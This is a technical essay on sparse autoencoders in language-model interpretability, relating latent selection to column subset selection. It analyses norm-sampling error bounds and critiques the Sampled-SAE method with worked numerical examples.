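# Choosing Sparse Autoencoder Features by Norm, Leverage or Volume: Error Bounds and the Fate of Rare Features

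## Sparse autoencoder features as columns of a matrix

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to describe the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise in the text, such as a legal citation or a passage in French. The method is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by studying their internal workings.

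A sparse autoencoder can have too many features for anyone to study them all, and some methods use only some of the features for any given batch of text. Column subset selection is a similar problem in numerical linear algebra, where the goal is to choose a few columns of a large matrix whose combinations closely approximate all the others. Mathematicians have proved error bounds for several ways of choosing columns, including by their length, by their leverage score (roughly, a column's share in the main directions of the matrix) and by the volume that a set of columns spans. Applying these results to a sparse autoencoder takes care because it involves more than one matrix, and a bound for one may mean little for another.

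### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector for each token, which is a list of d numbers. The dimension d is 768 in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that is still common in experiments, and several thousand in larger models.

Each of the d numbers tends to respond to several unrelated properties of the text, so reading it as a single property mostly fails. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation they call superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the activation space and allowing some overlap between directions. In their introductory example, they trained a network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of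 the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

Sparsity helps because features that are rarely active are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees, so that each pair of directions has inner product −1/2. If one feature is active with strength t, a readout along its own direction gives t, and a readout along either of the other two gives −t/2. A rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these false readings. If all three features are active at equal strength, however, their vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that input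 from one with no active features.

In high dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller. For m directions of unit length in d dimensions, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of distinct directions add up to at least m(m − d)/d, a classical bound that Shi and colleagues review. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.035, which is small, though many small overlaps can add up. A language model may also leave some features out altogether, and no autoencoder can recover those. In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), where every feature is equally important, the network leaves out some features in one regime even though it lets directions overlap.

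### Encoder, latents and decoder

Write one activation vector x as a row of d numbers. The encoder computes m pre-activations, a sparsity rule σ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions that remain:

$$a = xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = zD + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j .$$

Each of the m hidden units is called a latent. The j-th latent has activation $z_j$ on this token, and its decoder direction $d_j$ is the j-th row of D. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small. Here m is larger than d because the aim is to separate features that share dimensions, whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input by using m smaller than d. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used between 3,072 and 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small, 4 to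 32 times its width.

The words "latent" and "feature" should be used for different things. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, and a researcher has to establish whether it matches a feature of the language model. Shi and colleagues cite the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, who warn that 30 million latents would not prove that 30 million features exist.

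Without a sparsity rule the enterprise would be pointless, because with more directions than dimensions there are many ways to rebuild any vector. The older design uses a ReLU and adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. This penalty also shrinks the activations that survive. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided it with a rule called TopK, which fixes the number K of active latents directly:

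$$z_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest entries of } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

TopK spends the same budget on every token, however much or little there is to describe. BatchTopK, the variant that Bussmann and colleagues introduced, pools the budget. For a batch of B tokens, put the pre-activations into a table A with B rows and m columns, and let t be the BK-th largest entry of the whole table. Then

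$$Z_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij} & \text{if } A_{ij} \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If K = 2 and two tokens have pre-activations (5, 4, 3, 0.5) and (2, 1, 0.5, 0.2), TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. Because the latents a token keeps under BatchTopK depend on the other tokens in the batch, Bussmann and colleagues replace t with a fixed threshold after training. They estimate it by averaging each batch's smallest positive activation over many batches.

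### The matrices X, Z and D

Collect the activation vectors of N tokens as the rows of a matrix X, with N rows and d columns. Do the same with the latent activations to get Z, with N rows and m columns. The decoder D has m rows and d columns. Once the constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ has gone from every row of X, the autoencoder amounts to the approximation

$$X \approx ZD = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z^{(j)} d_j ,$$

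where $z^{(j)}$ is the j-th column of Z, a complete record of when latent j fired and how strongly. (Published papers differ in their conventions and often transpose one or more of these matrices.) Z always means the table after the sparsity rule, with its many zeros. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, also treat latents as columns and rank them by column norm over a batch, but they compute the norms from the pre-activations, before the sparsity rule applies.

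The squared norm of a column is its energy. If latent j is active on a fraction $p_j$ of the tokens, and $s_j$ is its mean squared activation on those tokens, then

$$E_j = \|z^{(j)}\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_{ij}^2 = N\,p_j\,s_j .$$

A latent's energy is proportional to how often it fires and to the square of its activation. Over a million tokens, a latent that fires on 10% of them with activation 1 has energy 100,000, the same as one that fires on 0.1% of them with activation 10.

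The energies of different latents are comparable only if their decoder directions have the same length. Halving $d_j$ and doubling every activation of latent j leaves the reconstruction unchanged but quadruples the energy. If the loss penalizes activations, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening directions. Bussmann and colleagues point to the usual remedy, which is to hold every decoder direction at length one. *IRIS* (2026), a study of image models, does this after every training step. For an autoencoder trained without this constraint, one can divide each direction by its length and multiply the latent's activations by that length. With unit-length directions, $E_j$ equals the total squared size of latent j's contributions to the reconstruction over the N tokens.

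The budget K also sets the average firing frequency of the latents, which is K/m because each token activates K of the m latents. With K = 32 and m = 12,288, one of the settings in the BatchTopK experiments, the average latent fires on one token in 384. Those experiments used batches of 4,096 tokens, in which the average latent fires about eleven times and a latent ten times rarer fires about once. For many latents, an energy measured on one batch therefore rests on very few activations. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it does not fire for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of latents die, and with them only 7% of the 16 million latents that they trained on GPT-4. The column of a dead latent is zero over any such stretch of text, so dropping it adds no error there, whereas dropping a rare latent can.

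### Column subset selection and the best possible error

Forget the autoencoder for a moment and take any matrix A. Papailiopoulos, Kyrillidis and Boutsidis (2014), in *Provable Deterministic Leverage Score Sampling*, state the column subset selection problem as follows: find c columns of A, forming a smaller matrix C, that minimise the size of $A - CC^{+}A$. Here $C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of C, and multiplying by $CC^{+}$ replaces each column of A with the nearest combination of the chosen columns. What remains is the projection error, in squared Frobenius norm, which is just the sum of the squares of all entries:

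$$\text{err}(C) = \|A - CC^{+}A\|_F^2 .$$

A matrix with three tokens and three latents shows how this works:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Latents 1 and 2 fire on the same two tokens and have energy 5 each. Latent 3 fires only on the last token and has energy 4, so the total is 14. Suppose we keep latents 1 and 3. The best substitute for latent 2 is 4/5 of latent 1, since their inner product is 4 and latent 1 has energy 5. This projection recovers 16/5 = 3.2 of latent 2's energy and leaves an error of 1.8. Deleting latent 2 without a substitute would leave an error of 5, its full energy.

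To judge whether 1.8 is good one needs a standard of comparison, and the singular value decomposition supplies it. Every matrix is a sum

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

in which the left singular vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the right singular vectors $v_i$. The squared singular values $\sigma_i^2$ add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so each one measures how much of the total energy its direction carries. Hamm and Huang (2019), in *CUR Decompositions, Approximations, and Perturbations*, recall the classical fact that cutting the sum off after k terms gives the best possible approximation of rank k. Its error, the best rank-k error, is the energy in the discarded terms:

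$$\|A - A_k\|_F^2 = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2 .$$

The squared singular values of the small matrix Z are 9, 4 and 1, so the best rank-1 error is 4 + 1 = 5 and the best rank-2 error is 1. No choice of two columns can give an error below 1, because two columns span at most two dimensions.

| Approximation of Z | Error (of a total of 14) |
|---|---|
| Latent 1 alone, or latent 2 alone | 5.8 |
| Latent 3 alone | 10 |
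| Best rank 1 | 5 |
| Latents 1 and 2 | 4 |
| Latents 1 and 3, or latents 2 and 3 | 1.8 |
| Best rank 2 | 1 |

The two columns with the largest norms are the worst pair. They largely repeat each other, and together they contain nothing of latent 3.

### Rare features and weak directions

A feature that fires rarely does not necessarily lie along a direction that carries little energy. The distinction matters because error bounds concern energy.

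In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 tokens, latent A fires on exactly one token, with activation 40, and no other latent fires there, so its column is perpendicular to every other column and has energy 1,600. Latents B and C both fire on the same 500 tokens. Their activations are 1.1 and 0.9 on half of those tokens and 0.9 and 1.1 on the other half, so each has energy 505. The squared singular values of the three columns are 1,600, 1,000 and 10. The strongest direction in this matrix belongs to latent A, the rarest feature. The weakest, with 10 of 2,610 units of energy, is the difference between B and C, which each fire on half of all tokens. An approximation that discards this direction keeps what B and C have in common but makes them indistinguishable.

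A rare feature can also be weak. If latent A had fired with activation 2, its energy would have been 4, less than the energy of the difference between B and C.

In a real autoencoder, a rare latent seldom fires alone, since many other latents are active on the same token. This overlap matters little when the other latents are frequent. If a frequent latent fires with constant activation on 500 tokens, including A's single token, the cosine between the two columns is only $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.04. Frequent latents spread their energy over many tokens, so their columns cannot closely approximate one whose energy is all on a single token, but the column of another rare latent that fires on that token easily can.

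### Latents, directions or tokens

A selection rule needs a matrix to act on, and a sparse autoencoder offers three. The same rule gives different results on each.

| Candidates | What one candidate is | Its norm | When two candidates overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns of Z | A latent's activations over N tokens | Square root of its energy | They fire on the same tokens |
| Rows of D | A decoder direction | 1 | They point the same way |
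| Rows of X | The activation vector of one token | Length of that vector | The model represents two tokens alike |

Selecting columns of Z means selecting latents by their behaviour on a particular text. Two latents with almost parallel directions in D are perpendicular in Z if they never fire together. If an approximation changes Z by E, the reconstruction changes by ED, and its squared error can be up to $\sigma_1(D)^2$ times that of E. For m unit-length rows in d dimensions, this worst-case factor is at least m/d, which is about 21 for 16,384 latents and d = 768. A bound on the error in Z therefore gives a weaker bound on the error in reconstructing X.

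Selecting decoder directions by norm achieves nothing. Norm sampling draws candidate j with probability

$$p_j = \frac{\|d_j\|^2}{\sum_{i} \|d_i\|^2} = \frac{1}{m},$$

because every direction has length one. This is a uniform lottery. In a thousand draws with replacement from 16,384 directions, each latent has about a 6% chance of turning up, whether it fires on every second token or once in a million. A rule that takes the longest directions fares no better, as all of them tie. (If the lengths do vary, they partly reflect the arbitrary scaling between D and Z.) Any rule that is to distinguish among decoder directions has to look at the angles between them, or bring in Z.

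The remaining option is to use activation vectors themselves as the dictionary instead of learned directions. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, start from a small set of common activations and go through the training tokens. For each token, they find the dictionary entry that correlates most with the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what is left until they have used a set number of entries. If the squared error still exceeds a threshold, they scale the activation to length one and add it to the dictionary. A rare kind of token can therefore get an entry on its first appearance if it is badly reconstructed. Training took about 1% as long as for a sparse autoencoder, and they could run the method on models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. When they put the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions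 worsened by a similar amount or slightly more than with sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of small open models, and by substantially more on Gemma 2.

### Why analysts prefer actual columns

The reason to select columns is interpretability, since the truncated singular value decomposition always has equal or lower error. Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan (2008) observe in *Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions* that the components of most matrix approximations are linear combinations of rows and columns, which are hard to interpret in terms of the original features of the data. A column of the original table has a name, such as blood pressure in a table of patients.

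The small matrix Z illustrates the difference. Its leading right singular vector is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of latents 1 and 2. The weakest is $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, latent 1 minus latent 2, but a negative amount of a latent has no meaning in the autoencoder, where activations are zero or positive. Actual columns avoid this problem. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* points out that columns selected from measured ion counts stay non-negative because the data are. Columns also keep their zeros, as *CTD*, a paper on decomposing larger arrays of data, notes, whereas singular vectors are generally dense. This is an advantage for latents because researchers usually work out what a latent means by looking at the tokens on which it fires, and a combination that is active on nearly every token is hard to interpret that way. Each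 ITDA entry is already labelled with the prompt and token it came from.

Autoencoders were linked to column selection before current language models existed. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (2015) reduces building a sparse linear encoder to column subset selection. Its encoder has sparse weights, so each hidden unit depends on only a few input variables, which already have names. A modern sparse autoencoder has dense weights and sparse activations. People or other language models name its features afterwards by inspecting examples, so the names are only as good as that inspection.

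The bounds therefore measure something different from what analysts want. In the small matrix, latents 1 and 3 give an error of 1.8, and so do latents 2 and 3. If latent 1 marks the names of courts and latent 2 marks case citations, the two selections keep different concepts with the same error. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by covering the space densely with directions, but would reveal no structure. A proved bound on the projection error limits how much energy the selection loses, but leaves open whether it keeps the interpretable columns, including the ones that rarely fire.

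## Selecting latents by column norm and the bounds that apply

The simplest way to choose columns of a matrix is to keep the longest ones. Oozeer and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder, Sampled-SAE, that chooses latents this way for each batch of text. In support, they cite work on randomized matrix approximation, including a 2004 paper by Frieze, Kannan and Vempala, who drew columns at random with probability proportional to their squared length and proved an error bound. Sampled-SAE differs from that method in two ways that affect which bounds apply. It takes the top latents instead of drawing them at random, and it sets the rest to zero instead of approximating them with the ones it keeps.

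### The Sampled-SAE algorithm

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations in a batch, so a latent that seldom fires but fires very strongly always gets a place. Oozeer and colleagues call this an "activation lottery" and argue that such latents crowd out others that fire more often at moderate strength. Their remedy is a filter ahead of BatchTopK. For each batch of B tokens, the algorithm takes these steps:

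1. Compute the table A of pre-activations, with B rows and m columns.
2. Give each latent j a score $q_j$ that depends on its column of A.
3. Keep the Kℓ latents with the highest scores as the candidate pool, and set all other columns to zero.
4. Apply BatchTopK to the remaining table, keeping its BK largest entries.
5. Decode, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary loss.

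Each batch gets a new pool of latents. A latent outside the pool contributes nothing to any token's reconstruction in that batch, so the reconstruction error produces no gradient for its weights.

ℓ controls the size of the pool. In the earlier example with K = 2 and two tokens, the pre-activations were (5, 4, 3, 0.5) and (2, 1, 0.5, 0.2). The squared column norms are 29, 17, 9.25 and 0.29, so with ℓ = 1 the pool consists of latents 1 and 2. Their four entries are 5, 4, 2 and 1, and all are kept because the budget is also four. Plain BatchTopK would have kept 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the filter replaces the 3 with the 1.

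The same thing happens at ℓ = 1 for any batch. With K latents in the pool and B tokens in the batch, there are BK entries, which is exactly the BatchTopK budget, so every positive entry survives. Negative entries drop out because the zeros in the masked columns are larger. All tokens in the batch therefore share the same K decoder directions, except where their entries are negative.

At the other extreme, when ℓ = m/K, the pool contains all m latents and the method is ordinary BatchTopK. Oozeer and colleagues give this limit as n/K, where n is the width of the activation vectors, but this must be a slip. They trained on Pythia-160M, whose activation vectors have width 768, and used 65,536 latents and K = 60. Using the width would give a limit of 12.8, but the pool includes every latent only when ℓ reaches about 1,092. They tested ℓ from 1 to 100, so their largest pool held 6,000 latents,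 or 9% of the dictionary.

A small pool also makes its latents fire often, whichever score selects them. If BatchTopK keeps its full BK entries from a pool of Kℓ latents, the average latent is active on a fraction 1/ℓ of the tokens in the batch. This is 20% at ℓ = 5 and 1% at ℓ = 100, compared with 0.09% when BatchTopK uses the whole dictionary. Oozeer and colleagues found more latents active on over 10% of tokens when they used norm scores. They attribute this to the scores favouring consistent latents, but at least part of the effect follows from the size of the pool.

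### What the four scores select

Oozeer and colleagues tried four scores. In the table, $a^{(j)}$ is column j of A, and $r_{bj}$ is token b's share of that column's total.

| Score | Formula for $q_j$ | Purpose, according to Oozeer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | $\lVert a^{(j)}\rVert$ | Reward stable activity over occasional extremes |
| Squared L2 | $\lVert a^{(j)}\rVert^2+\lambda$, with λ = 0.01 | Reward total energy, from frequency or intensity |
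| Entropy | $-\sum_b r_{bj}\log(r_{bj}+\epsilon)$ | Reward latents that specialise |
| Uniform | a constant | Choose at random, as a baseline |

The first two scores select the same top Kℓ latents, whatever the value of λ, because squaring positive numbers and adding the same constant to each does not change their order. The authors' probing results are consistent with this. At ℓ = 5, the L2 score and a score labelled "Leverage", which appears to be squared L2, have the same accuracy to four decimals in every row. But the lists of the best latents differ between the two scores. If the code matches the formulas, those differences come from the randomness of training or from rounding, rather than from the scores.

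The description of the L2 score contains an arithmetical error with larger consequences. Oozeer and colleagues write that a latent firing with activation 10 on half of the tokens scores higher than one firing with activation 100 on 5% of them. The mean squares over all tokens are

$$0.5\times 10^2 = 50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\times 100^2 = 500,$$

so the rare latent has ten times the energy, and its column is about 3.2 times as long. Adding up plain activations would only produce a tie, at 5 per token for both latents. A score that adds up the r-th powers of the activations puts the frequent latent first only if r is below 1, and the norm uses r = 2.

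Filtering by norm therefore does little against the lottery. BatchTopK already favours large activations, and the norm favours them more by squaring them. The filter removes latents with little energy, which are mostly both rare and weak, but a rare latent with extreme activations passes easily. Even in the planted-feature trial that Oozeer and colleagues designed to study the problem, the rare, strong features have 2.5 times the expected energy of the frequent, weak ones.

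The entropy score comes closer to doing what Oozeer and colleagues wanted the norm to do. A latent that fires with equal strength on n tokens has entropy log n, whatever that strength is. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires on half of them scores 7.6, and one that fires on 5% scores 5.3. Oozeer and colleagues correctly explain that low entropy marks a latent that concentrates on a few inputs, and they say that the score favours such latents. The algorithm would have to negate the score to do that, because as printed it keeps the latents with the highest scores, which are those that fire most evenly, and drops the specialised ones.

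The uniform score gives every latent the same value, so the selection is random only if the software breaks ties at random, and it may not have done so. For this score at ℓ = 100, Oozeer and colleagues list the ten latents with the best automated explanations. The dictionary has 65,536 latents, but all ten have index numbers below 6,000, which is the size of the pool. If the indices were spread evenly, the probability of this would be under one in ten billion. Software that breaks ties by position would take the first 6,000 latents in every batch, which would make the "random" baseline a plain BatchTopK autoencoder with a smaller dictionary.

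### Which activations the score measures

The printed algorithm computes scores from raw pre-activations without applying a rectifier first, so a latent can earn a high norm from negative values. For example, a latent whose pre-activation is −3 on all 4,096 tokens of a batch has a squared norm of 36,864. A latent that fires with activation 10 on 5% of the tokens, and has pre-activation zero elsewhere, has a squared norm of about 20,500. The first latent ranks higher and takes up a place in the pool, although it never fires and so contributes nothing.

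The code may well differ from the formulas here. The entropy score takes the logarithm of each token's share, which only makes sense if no entry is negative, so Oozeer and colleagues probably rectified the table before computing at least that score.

Rectifying first would not remove the problem entirely, because BatchTopK later discards most of the positive entries too. Suppose the threshold for survival in some batch is 2. A latent with pre-activation 0.5 on every token has a squared norm of 1,024, slightly more than a latent that reaches 10 on ten tokens and is zero elsewhere. BatchTopK discards all of the first latent's entries and keeps all ten of the second's, so the energy $E_j$, which is computed from the matrix Z after the sparsity rule, ranks the second latent higher. Bounds for columns of Z would require ranking by $E_j$, which the algorithm cannot do before it has run BatchTopK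 once.

Oozeer and colleagues at least restore the decoder directions to unit length after each training step. They list a "lack of theoretical guarantees" among their limitations, as they have no proof that Sampled-SAE approximates features better than BatchTopK and no adversarial case in which BatchTopK does badly. They also found no strong justification for any particular score. They note that leverage scores have stronger guarantees, but say they used norms because norms take little computation.

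### Norm sampling and its additive bound

Norm sampling is the method of Frieze, Kannan and Vempala. Applied to Z, it makes c independent draws, each of which picks latent j with probability

$$\pi_j = \frac{E_j}{\|Z\|_F^2} .$$

The same latent can come up more than once. Let C be the matrix of drawn columns. Epperly (2025), in *Make the Most of What You Have*, a thesis on randomized matrix algorithms, gives their result in the form of an average over the draws. For every target rank k,

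$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Z-CC^{+}Z\|_F^2 \;\le\; \|Z-Z_k\|_F^2+\frac{k}{c}\,\|Z\|_F^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the best rank-k error. The second is the slack, a fraction k/c of the total energy. The target rank k can be chosen freely in the analysis and is unrelated to the budget K. Reducing the slack to a fraction ε of the total energy requires c = k/ε draws, for example 1,000 draws for k = 100 and a slack of 10%. The number of latents in the dictionary does not appear in the bound.

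The proof is short and explains why the probabilities should follow the squared norms. Let $u_i$, $v_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the singular vectors and values of Z, and write $v_i(j)$ for the entry of $v_i$ that belongs to latent j. Multiplying Z by $v_i$ gives $\sigma_i u_i$, a weighted sum over all the columns. One can estimate that sum from the drawn columns $j_1,\dots,j_c$ alone by dividing each by its probability, as a pollster gives more weight to respondents who were unlikely to be in the sample:

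$$w_i=\frac1c\sum_{t=1}^{c}\frac{v_i(j_t)}{\pi_{j_t}}\,z^{(j_t)} .$$

On average $w_i$ equals $\sigma_i u_i$. Its expected squared error is at most

$$\frac1c\sum_j\frac{v_i(j)^2\,E_j}{\pi_j}=\frac{\|Z\|_F^2}{c},$$

since $E_j/\pi_j$ is the same number for every latent and the squared entries of $v_i$ add up to one. Now assemble the estimates for the top k directions into the matrix $W=\sum_{i\le k}w_iv_i^{\top}$. Every column of W is a combination of drawn columns. Because the $v_i$ are perpendicular, the squared error of W splits into separate parts:

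$$\|Z-W\|_F^2=\sum_{i\le k}\|\sigma_iu_i-w_i\|^2+\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2 .$$

The first sum is at most $k\|Z\|_F^2/c$ on average, and the second is the best rank-k error. The projection $CC^{+}Z$ has the smallest error of any combination of the drawn columns, so its error is no larger than that of W.

Papers quote different sample sizes for this result. Wang and Singh (2015), in *Provably Correct Algorithms for Matrix Column Subset Selection with Selectively Sampled Data*, state the bound in unsquared norms, where a slack of ε requires on the order of $k/\epsilon^2$ columns. *Fast Length-Squared Sampling for Positive-Semidefinite Matrices* (2026) also quotes $k/\epsilon^2$, from a theorem that Drineas, Kannan and Mahoney published in 2006, but that theorem is about approximating the top k left singular directions from the sampled columns, whereas the bound above uses the whole span of C.

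Wang and Singh also give a version that holds with probability 1 − δ for a single sample instead of on average. It multiplies the slack by 1/δ, or 20 for 95% confidence. The norms in their version can be approximate. If each estimated energy is within a factor of 1 ± α of the true one, the slack grows by a factor of (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 1.22 for 10% errors.

That condition limits what we can infer about a longer text from a single batch. With 65,536 latents, K = 60 and batches of 4,096 tokens, a latent ten times rarer than the average is absent from about two thirds of batches under plain BatchTopK, if its firings are independent. Its estimated energy in those batches is zero, and multiplying by 1 + α cannot correct that. The bound therefore holds for the batch used to compute the norms, but it does not extend to the whole corpus for latents that the batch missed.

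### What the slack can hide

An additive bound allows large relative errors in weak directions. Suppose that 60 latents are active per token with a mean squared activation of 1. A batch of 4,096 tokens then has a total energy of 245,760. Drawing 6,000 latents by norm sampling would give a slack at k = 60 of 1% of this total, or about 2,460. A latent that fires once in the batch, with activation 5, has energy 25, so the selection could lose about 98 such latents entirely without exceeding the slack.

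*Spectral Methods for Matrices and Tensors* (2010) states that sampling by squared length gives an error relative to the norm of the whole matrix, and that the approximation is "no good" for the low singular values. Wang and Singh compare this additive bound with a relative bound, which limits the error to a multiple of the best rank-k error. When a matrix has rank exactly k, a relative bound guarantees perfect reconstruction, while the additive bound still allows an error of k/c times the total energy.

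Epperly reports that the analysis is tight in the worst case, so a better proof could not remove this weakness. If the best rank-k error is a fraction η of the total energy, then on the worst matrices norm sampling needs on the order of k/η columns before its error becomes comparable to the best one. This number grows as k directions capture more of the energy, so norm sampling compares worse with the ideal when a few directions describe the matrix well. If 100 directions capture 99% of the energy, it needs on the order of 10,000 columns.

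*Multiplicative Rank-1 Approximation using Length-Squared Sampling* (2019) shows that norm sampling achieves a relative error bound for rank 1 with on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples, and gives a simple example that rules this out for rank 2. In the example, the best rank-2 error is zero, but reaching it requires one particular point that a sample of constant size will probably miss. The same can happen with latents. If all but one of them are multiples of a single column, and the remaining one carries 1% of the energy, then 20 draws miss it with probability 82%. That latent is then lost entirely, even though the error is small as a share of the total energy.

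### The error from setting latents to zero

The bound does not cover Sampled-SAE, which selects latents without a random draw (except, perhaps, in the uniform baseline). The proof requires every nonzero column to have a chance of selection so that the estimates are unbiased, but a cut-off by rank gives most columns no chance. The projection $CC^{+}Z$ also replaces each dropped latent with a combination of the kept ones, which amounts to giving the kept latents new decoder directions for that batch. Sampled-SAE instead sets the dropped latents to zero and leaves the decoder unchanged.

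A different bound does apply to setting latents to zero. Take a trained autoencoder, let T be the set of dropped latents, and write $Z_T$ and $D_T$ for their columns of Z and rows of D. The reconstruction loses exactly $Z_TD_T$. With decoder directions of length one, the size of this loss is

$$\|Z_TD_T\|_F^2=\sum_{j\in T}E_j+\sum_{\substack{i,j\in T\\ i\neq j}}\langle z^{(i)},z^{(j)}\rangle\,\langle d_i,d_j\rangle .$$

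If the dropped directions are perpendicular to each other, the second sum is zero and the loss equals the dropped energy. If all the directions in the dictionary are perpendicular to each other, the best pool of any size consists of the latents with the highest energy, so selection by norm is optimal.

Otherwise the second sum counts pairs of dropped latents that fire on the same tokens and point in related directions. Two latents with identical activations and identical directions lose 4E together, where E is the energy of each, because their contributions add up before squaring. With opposite directions they cancel and lose nothing. In every case

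$$\|Z_TD_T\|_F^2\;\le\;\sigma_1(D_T)^2\sum_{j\in T}E_j ,$$

where $\sigma_1(D_T)$ is the spectral norm of the dropped decoder rows, their largest singular value. As with the whole decoder, multiplying a row of $Z_T$ by $D_T$ stretches it by at most that factor. The pair with identical directions has $\sigma_1(D_T)^2=2$ and reaches the limit.

This factor makes the bound loose for a large dictionary. With 65,536 latents and a pool of 6,000, the filter drops 59,536 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so $\sigma_1(D_T)^2$ is at least 77.5. The bound is below the full reconstruction's energy only if the dropped energy is less than about 1.3% of the full reconstruction's energy.

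Because few latents are active on each token, treating tokens separately gives a better estimate. If r dropped latents are active on a token, only their directions matter there. When no two of these directions have a cosine above μ in absolute value, the factor for that token is at most 1 + (r − 1)μ. With cosines of up to 0.1, the factor is at most 1.4 if five active latents are dropped, and at most 6.9 if all 60 latents active on a token are dropped. The dropped energy is therefore a fair guide to the error on tokens that lose only a few latents.

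The share of energy a pool leaves out depends on how unequal the latents' energies are. If energy fell in proportion to 1/rank across the 65,536 latents, the top 6,000 would leave out 20% of it and the top 300 would leave out 46%. If it fell in proportion to 1/rank², the top 60 would leave out only 1%. Anyone with a trained autoencoder can measure the omitted share directly, without a theorem about sampling.

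Sampled-SAE runs BatchTopK after the filter, so entries of the pool that were previously below the threshold fill the places left by dropped latents, as the 1 replaced the 3 in the small example. The reconstruction therefore loses $Z_TD_T$ but gains new terms, which may offset part of the resulting error or add to it. The bound describes removing latents from a trained autoencoder. During training, the weights also adapt to the filter, and no bound on a fixed matrix covers that.

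### Ten copies of one column

Selection by norm looks much worse when the kept latents can be used to reconstruct the dropped ones. Suppose Z has ten identical columns with energy 1.01 each, and nine more columns with energy 1 each that are perpendicular to the ten and to each other. The total energy is 19.1. Selecting the ten columns with the largest norms keeps the ten copies, which span only one dimension. Projecting onto that dimension recovers nothing of the other nine columns, so the error is 9, or 47% of the total. Keeping one copy and the other nine columns would give zero error, which is the best rank-10 error because Z has rank 10.

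Setting the dropped latents to zero reverses the ranking of the same two pools. If all decoder directions are perpendicular, keeping the ten copies loses 9 units, while keeping one copy and the nine others loses nine copies, or 9.09 units. Top-norm selection is therefore optimal, by a small margin. The ten copies always fire together, but each adds its own direction to the reconstruction, so removing nine of them removes nine directions. A refitted decoder could avoid this loss by giving the remaining copy the sum of all ten directions. Training a Sampled-SAE permits some refitting of this kind, but with one decoder for all batches, whereas the projection fits each batch separately.

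Ranking by norm can still fail when more columns are kept. Take 100 copies of one column with energy 1.01 and 900 copies of a second, perpendicular column with energy 1. The top 100 columns are all copies of the first, so the error is 900 out of a total energy of 1,001, although keeping one column of each kind would give zero error. Norm sampling with 100 draws has an expected error of at most 2% of the total, by the additive bound with k = 2, and in practice it almost certainly picks both kinds. No additive bound like the one for norm sampling can therefore hold for deterministic selection by norm. *Topics in Matrix Sampling Algorithms* (2011), a thesis that reviews these methods, described it as an open question whether any deterministic algorithm achieves a similar bound.

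With top-norm selection, the projection error is still at most the dropped energy, because the projection could approximate every dropped column by zero. In the ten-copies example, the error equals this limit.

Random draws also waste places on copies, though less badly. Ten draws from the ten-copies matrix miss each of the nine perpendicular columns with probability 58%, for an expected error of about 5.3. The additive bound is uninformative at this sample size, since k/c is 1 for k = 10. With 100 draws the expected error falls to about 0.04. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of sampling by squared norm, which often works better than uniform sampling but can fail when the long rows or columns are nearly dependent on one another.

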